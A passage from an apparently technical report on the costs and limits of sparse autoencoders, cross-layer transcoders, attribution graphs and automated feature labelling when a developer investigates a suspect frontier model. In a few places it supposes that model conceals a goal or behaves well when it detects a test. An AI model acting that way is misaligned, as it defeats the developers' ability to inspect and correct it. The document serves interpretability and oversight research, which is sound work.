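Several groups have looked for ways to reduce the resources these runs need, and three of them have worked on the stored activations. SAE training normally uses each activation once. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested how many distinct activations are needed if training replays them. They trained SAEs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the total number of training tokens fixed and varying the fraction that were distinct from 1 down to 1/128. Reconstruction improved quickly as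 the number of distinct activations grew, then levelled off.

Replaying stored activations reportedly cuts storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss of quality, with the largest reduction for the smallest dictionary. With 1.28 billion training tokens, an SAE with 16,000 features did as well on 20 million activations replayed 64 times as it did on fresh ones throughout. An SAE with 131,000 features needed 160 million, a reduction of at most 8 times. At this number of training tokens, the number of distinct activations needed doubled whenever the dictionary size did, staying at about 1,200 per feature.

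If that ratio holds for much larger dictionaries, a 16-million-feature SAE needs about 20 billion distinct activations. That is half the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used, and far more than Goodfire harvested. For the 30-million-feature CLT on Kimi K2, 600 million distinct tokens are enough if each layer's 490,000 features act like a separate SAE, and the 28 petabytes of activations shrink to about one petabyte. If the requirement instead follows the total number of features, there is no saving. Koriagin and colleagues tested only single-layer SAEs on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

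Replay can also miss rare concepts, because a dictionary can't learn a concept that never occurs in the stored text. If a concept appears in one token out of *n*, and tokens are treated as independent, the chance that a store of *U* tokens misses it is (1 − 1/*n*)^*U*. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a store of 600 million has a 55% chance of missing it, while a store of 16 billion would almost certainly include it. This matters more to someone investigating a model than to most users, because whatever made the developer suspicious may well be that rare.

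The other approach keeps every activation but uses fewer bits for each number. Draye and colleagues stored 8-bit numbers and compressed the files, which cut the activations for their Llama 3.2 1B run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) went down to 4 bits on two small open models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. Yeung trained one SAE on the full-precision activations and another on the compressed ones, then counted how many features of the first had a close match in the second.

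That count needs a comparison because SAE training is very unstable. On GPT-2, retraining on the same data with a different random seed, which changes the starting point and the order of the text, preserved only 23% of the features. Yeung therefore treated 23% as the floor, below which compression does more damage than retraining. Sixteen-bit storage kept 61%. Plain 4-bit storage, with one scale for all the numbers in an activation, kept 16%, which is below the floor. A few positions in the activation hold much larger numbers than the rest, and fitting them in leaves hardly any precision for the others. Rescaling each position by its own average and spread before 4-bit storage raised the share kept to 38%.

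The reconstruction error hardly changed between 16-bit storage and the better 4-bit formats, so a developer who tracked only that error would not notice that the features had changed. With proper rescaling, 4-bit storage would reduce the 28 petabytes for Kimi K2 to 7. That reduction is useful, but storage space was not what delayed a laboratory with a thousand spare chips. Smaller files help mostly because the chips can read them faster, and they probably matter much more to academic groups.

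### Doing less arithmetic

Reducing the arithmetic saves more time. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) count six large matrix multiplications in each SAE training step. At two operations per matrix entry, this gives the formula's 12·N·d operations per token. One of the six, the encoder's forward pass, has to score every feature to find the active ones. The other five mostly multiply by zero, because few features are active on any one token. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, routines that do those five only for the active features, which at best cuts the arithmetic to a sixth.

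Sparse kernels could reduce computation far more for a CLT, because most of its parameters are in the decoders. Anthropic did not use them for its CLTs but estimated that they could cut the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For Kimi K2 that is a factor of at most 30, which would cut the 30-million-feature CLT from 361,000 H100-hours to about 12,000. McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels in Gemma Scope 2 and report that the number of operations then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than to its square.

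The actual gain is smaller because chips are slow at picking out scattered entries. Draye and colleagues found that, for a dictionary with 32 times as many features as the activation has numbers, sparse decoding was faster than dense decoding once fewer than about 100 features were active per token. For a dictionary with 8 times as many, the threshold was about 20. Dictionaries start training with many active features and become sparser, so the team's library starts with dense decoding and switches to sparse decoding later. In the Llama run, the number of active features per token fell below 100 about a third of the way through.

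Network speed would then limit how fast a CLT could be trained on Kimi K2. Storing the CLT's parameters would still take about 1,000 H100s, and in the set-up described earlier each chip sends about 1.75 megabytes for every token. A link of 50 gigabytes a second can handle 28,600 tokens a second, so 16 billion tokens would take at least six and a half days, even if the arithmetic took almost no time. That is less than half the 15 days from the dense calculation. To go faster, a developer would need more copies of the CLT, or the different way of dividing the decoder that Anthropic outlined but did not build. McDougall and colleagues also divided the decoders among many chips, and they kept the number of copies low to avoid slow exchanges of data between them.

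Mudide and colleagues reduced the remaining multiplication with Switch SAEs, which replace one large SAE with many small ones and a router, a tiny network that sends each activation to just one of them. With 64 small SAEs, the encoder scores only a 64th of the features for each activation. On one layer of GPT-2 small, after 820 million training tokens, Switch SAEs often needed about a tenth of the compute to match an ordinary SAE's reconstruction error.

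Switch SAEs need more features because some concepts appear in activations sent to different small SAEs, and each of these has to learn its own copy. Between 5% and 10% of the features were near-duplicates, which means more labels to write and more confusing graphs. Switch SAEs also did worse on MLP and attention outputs than on the residual stream. The method may therefore not help with transcoders and CLTs, which predict MLP outputs and need the most compute.

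Low-precision training saves memory rather than operations. In the earlier estimate of six bytes per parameter, four hold Adam's running averages. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire tried eleven combinations of lower precision on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Training with 16-bit parameters and 8-bit averages used 45% of the memory of full 32-bit training and ran 1.41 times as fast, with no measurable drop in performance on a standard set of 113 classification tasks.

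However, SAEs trained with 8-bit averages rebuilt the activation at the start of a text with 23 times the error of full-precision SAEs. This activation is many times larger than usual, about 14 times in Gemma, and the test left it out of the training data. Rounding up or down at random, in proportion to how close each option is, cut the error to about twice that of full precision and took 1.6% more time. Some SAEs also learn a threshold for each feature. In these, 8-bit averages rounded the threshold updates away, leaving 70 active features per token, compared with 17 at full precision. Keeping only the threshold averages in full precision largely restored normal behaviour.

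Using four bytes per parameter instead of six would lower the minimum for the 30-million-feature CLT on Kimi K2 from about 1,000 H100s to about 680. That CLT would still be a far bigger job than anything in these experiments. Their largest SAE had a million features and ran on a single H100 for 200 steps, to show that it fit. It processed 4,096 tokens in 0.78 seconds, which is about 15% of the chip's peak speed by the formula. The speed was low partly because the chip was also running Gemma and recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

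McDougall and colleagues shortened the training of their CLTs and other multi-layer dictionaries by initializing them with features from single-layer dictionaries instead of random numbers. Single-layer dictionaries train quickly and can all train at the same time. Combining all their features gave many duplicates, because the same concept appears in successive layers. They therefore chose features starting from the earliest layer, and each time they chose one, they excluded the most similar feature in each later layer. The assembled dictionary started with too many active features per token, so they gradually lowered the limit on this number over the first 50,000 training steps.

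In the example McDougall and colleagues show, a dictionary spanning several layers, the features pointed in much the same directions at the end as at the start, which suggests that much of the learning had already happened in the single-layer stage. They say that the method reduces elapsed time but do not say by how much. It would also help a developer in a hurry because the single-layer dictionaries are useful in themselves and would be ready days before the CLT.

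### Reusing a predecessor's dictionaries

A developer can also start from dictionaries that it trained for another model. Companies usually train a base model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to hold conversations and follow instructions. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries from scratch only on the base models. For each chat model, they copied the base model's dictionaries and continued training them on conversations made up of questions from two public datasets and the chat model's own answers. The copies converged faster than new dictionaries would have, and researchers could compare their features one by one with the originals. Google's earlier experiments had suggested that continued training leaves most features in place.

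Suppose the suspect model and its predecessor come from the same base model, and the developer already has a 30-million-feature CLT for the predecessor. If adapting it takes a tenth of the original 16 billion tokens, which is a guess, the job needs 36,000 H100-hours without sparse kernels, or a day and a half on 1,000 chips instead of 15 days. The developer could also keep most of the feature labels. Training a CLT from scratch would not allow that, because even two SAEs trained on the same activations of the same model can share fewer than a quarter of their features, as Yeung found on GPT-2. Training on ten times as many tokens raised the overlap only to 42%.

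If the suspect model comes from a new base model, the old dictionaries are of little use. Each base model starts from random parameters, and nothing makes a concept's direction the same from one model to the next. A dictionary for Kimi K2 would run on Kimi K3, since their activations have the same width, but there's no reason to expect its features to mean anything there. The developer could reuse its code, training settings and collection of texts, which may save weeks of engineering, but it would need all the machine time again.

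Even with a shared base model, reuse can fail if the new model works with a kind of text that was rare in the old dictionary's training data. Goodfire found that the active features changed sharply between the user's prompt, R1's reasoning and its final answer. Strengthening features at the start of the reasoning did not work properly until R1 had written its usual opening words, and the researchers suspected that R1 treated those words as part of the prompt. A dictionary trained on ordinary text and short conversations might describe the prompt well and the reasoning badly, and the reasoning is often the part that matters when investigating a suspect model.

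Further training may also cause problems by making some activations much larger. In the low-precision experiments, unfamiliar tokens caused a great deal of trouble only when their activations were large. chanind-goodfire found a similar weakness in full-precision SAEs, and a larger dictionary made it worse. On unfamiliar large activations, an SAE with 32,768 features had 2.8 times its usual reconstruction error, and one with 131,072 features had 17 times its usual error. A frontier-scale dictionary, with millions of features, may therefore transfer less well than the small ones in Gemma Scope 2.

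The most worrying failure, which averages would hide, is that further training may have given the suspect model a concept its predecessor lacked, such as a goal it conceals, and the old dictionary has no feature for it. Continuing to train the dictionary can add one, by changing an existing feature or reviving a dead one, but only if the concept occurs often enough in the new text. Ordinary conversations may not contain it at all.

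The developer can check for most of this within hours, because running an existing dictionary over new activations takes no training. It would measure the reconstruction error on ordinary text, on the model's long reasoning and on the transcripts that raised the alarm, then compare each with the predecessor's error on the same texts. If the error has risen only on the alarming transcripts, the old dictionary is probably missing something that matters there, and the developer should add many more texts like them to the continued training.

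## How much of the model the tools capture

Reconstruction error is also the simplest measure of how much of a model a dictionary captures. Researchers use several others, and a dictionary that does well on one can do badly on another. A developer who reads that its tools capture 80% of the suspect model needs to know which measure was used.

### Variance explained

A raw squared error means little on its own, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the average activation. A result of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than predicting the average. The variance explained is 1 minus this normalized error.

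The 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku explained about 78% of the variance (a normalized error of 21.7%), with an average of 235 active features per token. Ameisen and colleagues also trained a 10-million-feature CLT on a small 18-layer research model. That CLT had an error of 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. Haiku's CLT had three times as many features, but its error was nearly twice as high. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs explain 70% to 80% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

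These percentages are averages over tokens, so they mostly reflect common patterns. If a concept occurs in one token in a million and the dictionary fails completely on those tokens, the average error rises by roughly one part in a million.

The figures for Haiku and the 18-layer model are also averages over layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured 844 of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 9B model, the error rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and jumped again at the very end. Ameisen and colleagues found that more abstract features are common in the middle layers. If CLTs behave like these SAEs, the average understates the error in the layers an investigator would most want to read.

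Explaining more of the variance in a model's activations also doesn't always preserve its behaviour better. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B, added a small trained correction to the output, and compared the result with a version that used transcoders. The neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately but kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that much of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

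A small error can also do a lot of damage. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss several times more than a random change of the same size. The missing 22% of Haiku's variance could therefore matter much more, or much less, than 22%.

### Running the model on the dictionary

A more direct test is to replace the model's real activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this at one layer of GPT-4 with their 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

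The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older and more popular measure, the fraction of loss recovered:

(loss with the activation set to zero − loss with the SAE) / (loss with the activation set to zero − normal loss)

Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed up to that point, so its predictions become terrible and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose zeroing raises the loss by 10 units. An SAE that raises it by 0.18 then scores 98.2%, even if training the model with a tenth of the compute would also raise the loss by 0.18. A developer whose team reports "98% of loss recovered" should ask what reduction in training compute would raise the loss by the same amount.

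Gao and colleagues also cut every text to 64 tokens, which they suggest may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours to appear. The 10% figure therefore doesn't cover long reasoning or long conversations.

For a CLT, the test can replace every MLP in the model at once. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model and count how often its most likely next token matches the original's. On the 18-layer model, the largest CLT matched on 50% of prompts. The researchers left out easy tokens by choosing prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the test is harder than ordinary text and the 50% does not mean the CLT captures half of what the model does.

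*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.7% agreement, for transcoders on Qwen3 0.6B, a model far smaller than any frontier model. It used 50 prompts for each stage of the task under study. The choice of prompts and the size of the model could easily account for most of the gap between the two results.

Even a 98.7% match rate is low for generating long text. If each token matched independently, the replacement model would reproduce 100 tokens in a row only 27% of the time, and its first mismatch would come after about 77 tokens on average. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because each reconstruction feeds the next. Researchers who want to explain a particular answer therefore don't run the replacement model on its own.

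### Scoring a graph

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add fixed quantities to make up for whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct, so that the replacement model's output exactly matches the real model's. These quantities appear in the attribution graph as error nodes, which nothing else in the graph feeds into. Two scores measure how much the graph relies on error nodes to reach that output.

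Suppose someone traces influence backwards from the output, choosing one input at each node at random in proportion to its strength, until they reach a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that the trace ends at a prompt token. The completeness score is the probability that a single step back avoids an error node, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.

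| Graphs | Model and prompts | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, CLT with 10 million features | 18-layer model, a representative prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary transcoders, 10 million features in total | same model and prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Draye and colleagues, CLTs | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The first two rows have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores because ordinary transcoders produce longer chains. On another example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path of 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. If every step has the same chance of avoiding an error node, the walk gets back to the prompt with probability 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the transcoders, close to the scores in the table. Longer computations would score even lower. With ten steps,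 the walk would get back to the prompt only 11% of the time at a completeness of 0.80, and 35% of the time at 0.90.

Better designs have raised replacement scores more than completeness scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes transcoders that share one budget of active features across all layers instead of giving each layer the same number. With 360 active features per token, their graphs averaged 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement over 100 prompts. With a fixed budget for each layer, completeness was 0.008 lower and replacement was 0.04 lower.

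Both scores count a feature as explained if the dictionary contains it, even if nobody knows what it represents. They also apply to the full graph, which is too big to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the most influential nodes and count everything they remove as error. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Their default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and cutting to 27 nodes reduced it to 0.58. The default graph therefore shows about 70% of the inputs to the nodes that matter, on a prompt that the method handles well.

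### What a bigger dictionary buys

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found that their largest dictionary for the model, with 12 million live features, had features for only about 60% of them. The obvious response to such gaps is to train a larger dictionary.

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as an SAE on GPT-4 grows. For 32 active features per token, their fitted formula becomes

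error ≈ 1.49 · N^(−0.163) + 0.20

where N is the number of features. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is a floor that does not depend on N, and including it made the formula fit the data much better. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggest that part of the activation may be noise without any structure for features to capture.

| Features | Error that shrinks | Floor | Total error |
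|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The last two rows extend the formula far beyond the sizes OpenAI trained, so they are guesses. If they are about right, adding features can't halve the 16-million-feature SAE's total error at this sparsity, because half of 0.30 is below the floor. Halving only the part of the error that shrinks as features are added would take 2^(1/0.163), or about 70, times as many features.

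Machine time grows as N^1.65, so the job takes about 1,100 times as much. For a model as wide as Kimi K2, reducing the total error from 0.30 to 0.25 takes about 35 million H100-hours for one layer, or 12 days on 120,000 chips.

Allowing more active features reduces the error somewhat. With 128 per token instead of 32, the formula gives an error of 0.23 for the 16-million-feature SAE, and the floor drops to 0.18. But each extra active feature is another node that somebody may have to read.

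*Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of this SAE, says that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need "billions or trillions of features". This refers to finding every concept, while the formula describes how well the features rebuild an activation. A trillion features could include nearly every concept a developer cares about and still leave a fifth of the variance unexplained.

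Finding every concept takes a lot of compute for a different reason. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) starts from a simple model in which each concept is either present or absent and takes one feature. Leaving out a concept that occurs in a fraction p of tokens adds p to the loss, while including it adds λp, where λ is the sparsity penalty. Including it therefore lowers the loss by p(1 − λ), so the best use of N features is to learn the N most common concepts.

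If the i-th most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the loss of a dictionary with N features falls as N^−α. If α is 0.163, the exponent in Gao's formula, a dictionary needs about 380 times as many features to reach concepts that are 1,000 times rarer. A developer investigating a strange behaviour is likely to need the rare concepts.

The simple model may be too optimistic. Some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces in the activations rather than single directions, such as the days of the week, which can lie around a circle. A dictionary can cover a circle with four features that each cover a wide arc or 24 that each cover a narrow one, and the loss keeps falling as the arcs get narrower. If the benefit of narrower arcs shrinks more slowly than the benefit of learning rarer concepts, training keeps adding features to the circle. Michaud and colleagues simulated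 a dictionary of 100 million features in which one common concept behaved this way, and the dictionary found only 3 million concepts.

They don't know whether real SAEs are in this situation. When they trained small SAEs on shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping, and the problem disappeared. If concepts in real models vary in the same way, curved surfaces may do little harm.

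Zaher and colleagues found signs that curvature matters in real models. When they fitted a separate scaling law to each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, error fell more slowly with dictionary size in layers whose activations were more curved. They then trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, where they could vary the curvature and the number of dimensions separately. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. In Gemma, they could estimate an error floor at only six layers, so the evidence for a floor there is thin.

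Their results also suggest that Gao's layer was a favourable one. It was five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and at that depth the Gemma models' error fell relatively quickly as the number of features grew, with an exponent within 0.03 of OpenAI's. The exponent was lower in the middle and final layers. Halving the error takes about 100 times as many features at an exponent of 0.15, and about 1,000 times as many at 0.10.

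A larger dictionary also contains more features that another training run wouldn't find. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with 32,000 to 1 million features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and looked for close matches in a second run that started from different random numbers. In the smallest dictionary, 9,800 features had a close match, nearly a third of the total. In the largest, 22,000 did, or about 2%. Most of the matched features in the smaller dictionaries, and about half in the largest, closely track a single neuron.

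The remaining features can still be useful. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on its phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. The larger dictionary would help an investigator searching for one very specific concept, but its features aren't a complete inventory of what the model contains.

None of these scaling measurements comes from a model with a trillion parameters. Larger models need more features to reach the same error, so the GPT-4 figures probably overstate how much of a 2026 model the tools would capture.

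### Whether a small part can stand for the whole

Attribution graphs are readable only if a small part of the model does most of the computation on a given prompt. A group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra tested this assumption twice in 2026, without using dictionaries, and got quite different results.

Both studies treat the model as a network of individual operations, such as one attention head moving information from one token to another or an MLP updating one token. For a 100-token text, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about 5 million such operations. The researchers keep some fraction of them, remove the rest, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the full model's.

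In the earlier study, *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) kept the operations that wrote the largest updates. Across 13 models with up to 13 billion parameters, the error fell roughly linearly as they kept more of the model. In OLMo 2 7B, an open model, keeping 30% of the operations recovered at most the top 20% of the probability. They concluded that language models generally compute densely, which would make it hard to capture their computation in a small graph.

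In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), the same researchers chose the operations differently. They scored each update relative to the others arriving at the same point, and built the subnetwork backwards from the output, always adding the strongest operation available. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 0.1% of the operations were now enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability. Recovering much more than 60% took about ten times as many operations.

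The same sort of model can therefore look dense or sparse depending on how well researchers choose which operations to keep, and a better method might find even smaller subnetworks. A small part of the model can reproduce its top prediction for the next token, but nobody has shown that a small part can reproduce the full distribution over possible next tokens, including the less likely ones.

A subnetwork that reproduces a model's most likely token may leave out the operations behind a less likely one. This matters for a suspect model, whose worrying behaviour may appear in only one run out of 200. An investigator can still build an attribution graph for the unlikely token, but the evidence that small subnetworks can reproduce a model's output comes from likely tokens.

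The first 0.1% of operations is also the least specific part of the computation. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, 20% of the components supplied 80% of the operations in subnetworks of that size, across all the texts. The smallest subnetworks mostly captured shallow statistics, such as how common a word is. Even 0.1% of 5 million is 5,000 operations, each carried out by a whole attention head or MLP that researchers would have to break down into features before they could interpret it.

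### What a graph leaves out at any size

Even a perfect dictionary would leave some gaps, because they come from how researchers build attribution graphs. The largest involves attention. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed, so their graphs show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to the tokens it did.

A simple example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that features for the earlier "Sally" led to this output. It leaves out the interesting part of the explanation, which is that the model looked back at that word because it had followed "Aunt" before.

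In this example, a reader can guess the rest. In a second example, the researchers asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. The graph attributes this answer to a feature that fires on text following "(b)", but it doesn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was right. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial, but much of the mechanism was still a guess. They report many other cases in which frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless.

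A developer could easily run into this problem. Suppose the suspect model behaves well when a line in its instructions suggests that someone is testing it. A graph might show that information from that line reached the answer, but it would not show what made the model pick that line out of thousands.

Attention is harder to explain than MLPs because an attention score depends on two tokens, the one attending and the one attended to, so the explanation consists of pairs of features. With 235 active features at each token, as in Haiku, each attention head has about 55,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. A follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that the graphs also add together all the heads that connect two features, which hides each head's contribution.

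Researchers have started to fill this gap, mostly for single heads or small models. A 2026 analysis in the Transformer Circuits Thread examined a head that helps with rhyme. Splitting its attention score into pairs of features showed that the head attended from "gleam" back to the line ending in "dream" because of the sound the two words share. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has built replacement models that cover attention as well as MLPs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes them available for Qwen3-1.7B. To do the same for a frontier-scale model, a developer would have to train another set of dictionaries and would be the first to find out how well they work at that size.

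Graphs also show only active features, but sometimes the explanation is that a feature stayed off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model confidently makes something up, the main cause may be that the "can't answer" features were off, which the graph doesn't show. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name such as Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

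Comparing pairs works when the investigator already suspects what is missing. It is harder when a model has failed to report a problem or refuse a request, because any of tens of millions of inactive features might be the relevant one.

Unusual prompts are the remaining problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a macro that steals passwords, scrambling the letters of the request and capitalizing them at random. Haiku refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They weren't surprised, because the CLT's training data contained little text like that.

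Adding many similar prompts to the dictionary's training text might fix this. More features alone wouldn't, because a dictionary learns features for what is common in that text.

Failures on scrambled text matter more to a developer investigating a suspect model than to most users of these tools, because the unusual inputs are the reason for the investigation. Ordinary inputs have usually already passed the company's tests without causing alarm, and the transcripts that raised suspicion probably involve something odd, such as a rare task, a very long run, or a situation the model had not met before. Both studies by Kervadec and colleagues also found that rare words and uncertain predictions require a larger share of the model's operations. This suggests that coverage of the suspicious transcripts will be worse than the published averages, which come mostly from short pieces of ordinary text.

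The developer can detect this failure from the error nodes. Before anyone starts reading graphs, the developer can compute the completeness score for every alarming transcript and set aside those where error nodes dominate. The score doesn't reflect what is missed because of frozen attention or silent features, so a graph can score 0.95 and still leave out the step that decided the answer.

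## Labelling and checking millions of features

Researchers can't interpret an attribution graph until its features have labels, and a new dictionary for a frontier model may contain tens of millions of unlabelled features.

### How a feature gets its label

Labelling starts with a program that runs the model over a large sample of text and records where each feature is active and how strongly. A person or a language model then writes a label for each feature from some of the passages where it is active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for finding bad labels, gives two examples. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is about mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is about spelling mistakes.

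The choice of passages affects the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* shows the labelling model 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Labels based only on a feature's strongest activations were precise but too narrow, while labels based on its whole range of activations were sometimes too broad to mean much.

The next step is to test whether the label predicts where the feature fires. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues gave a language model passages where a feature fired and passages where it didn't, and the model wrote an explanation to serve as the label. In the classification test that followed, a model received this label with a shuffled list of passages and had to pick out the ones where the feature fired.

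The research group EleutherAI calls this kind of test detection. It also uses a stricter test called fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether marks on tokens in each passage are in the right place. Both tests are usually scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of firing passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-firing passages that it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5.

The score depends heavily on which non-firing passages are used. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the label is just "the word stop", and the test has 100 firing passages and 100 random non-firing ones, one of which contains "stop". The scorer would misclassify only that passage, so this incomplete label would score 0.995. If all 100 non-firing passages contained "stop", the scorer would misclassify all of them, and the same label would score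 0.5.

Random passages are therefore an easy test, especially for rare features. This may partly explain why McDougall and colleagues found slightly better scores for features that fire less often. They also found that widening dictionaries had no significant effect on the scores.

### The bill for 30 million features

At one minute per feature, labelling 30 million features takes 500,000 hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years, and finishing in two weeks would take more than 6,000 people.

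Language models are far cheaper. EleutherAI measured 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per label. The table combines this with the published token counts for testing each label on 100 passages. The prices are from 2024, and "cheap model" means GPT-4o mini for labelling and Llama 70B for testing.

| Step | Tokens read per feature | Tokens written per feature | Cheap model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
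|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | 963 | 30 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Detection test | 17,000 | 240 | $176,000 | $1.7 million |
| Fuzzing test | 19,600 | 249 | $203,000 | $1.9 million |

Scoring labels costs much more than writing them, because the scorer processes only a few passages at a time and rereads its instructions with each batch. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labelling and scoring 540 features for about $50, of which $45 went on scoring. At that rate, 30 million features would cost about $2.8 million.

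A developer would run the labelling model on its own chips rather than pay 2024 list prices. If that model is as big as Kimi K2 and processes text at the speed of Goodfire's harvest, 14,000 tokens a second on eight chips, then processing the 29 billion tokens needed for the labels takes about 4,600 chip-hours, or under five hours on 1,000 chips. At Epoch AI's $1.95 per chip-hour, that costs about $9,000. Generating text is slower per token, but the labels are short. In 2024, EleutherAI measured 3.14 seconds per label with a compressed 70-billion-parameter model on one workstation card. At that rate, 1,000 such cards would take 26 hours. By either estimate, a developer could have a first set of labels within about a day.

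The two tests together require reading 1.1 trillion tokens, which would take a week on the same 1,000 chips. Reusing the computation for the repeated instructions would cut this to about two days and $100,000, not counting the time to write the answers. EleutherAI's measured speed was much lower. At 4.29 seconds per five passages, a single test would take a month on 1,000 of its cards. A developer in a hurry would do better to test a random sample of 10,000 features, which is enough to estimate the share of poor labels to within about a percentage point, and then test every feature that its conclusions depend on.

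The labeller also needs enough passages for each feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* collected them from 10 million tokens, and 15% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 never fired on that text. With 30 million features and 235 active per token, as in Haiku's CLT, each feature would fire only 78 times on average in 10 million tokens, and rare features would fire far less often. The developer should collect passages from the text it harvested for training, which is over a thousand times longer.

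### What the scores are worth

Paulo and Belrose (2025) labelled every feature in two dictionaries of 32,768 features and ran the detection test on each label, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. A typical label therefore gives a rough idea of where its feature fires, but a substantial minority of labels are only a little better than guessing.

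In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features*, using a better labeller didn't help much. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as labels by Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to labels by a person. The test scores partly agree with human judgement. Across 81 labels, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.59 for detection scores.

However, a scorer can get a high score without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia, a public library of dictionaries, stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The test passages where a feature fired were usually cut to 17 tokens, with the strongest activation on the ninth. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979, while the language models that read the label and the passage scored 0.838.

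Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia doesn't store them, and the rule's score fell to 0.880 when he placed the marks on non-firing passages at random. He also found no sign that the language models had exploited the pattern, although very few items could have shown it. The pattern may therefore not have inflated the published scores, but a high score on these items is still weak evidence for a label. On passages of natural text cut at random points, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. This shows that the labels do carry information, and any developer can run the same check.

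Even a score that passes this check reveals little about the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that dictionaries for a model with random parameters, which has learned nothing, can score much like dictionaries for a trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for dictionaries with parts frozen at random values. With the encoder frozen, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7. A good score shows that a person can describe where a feature fires, but the feature may play no part in the model's reasoning.

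### Where labels mislead

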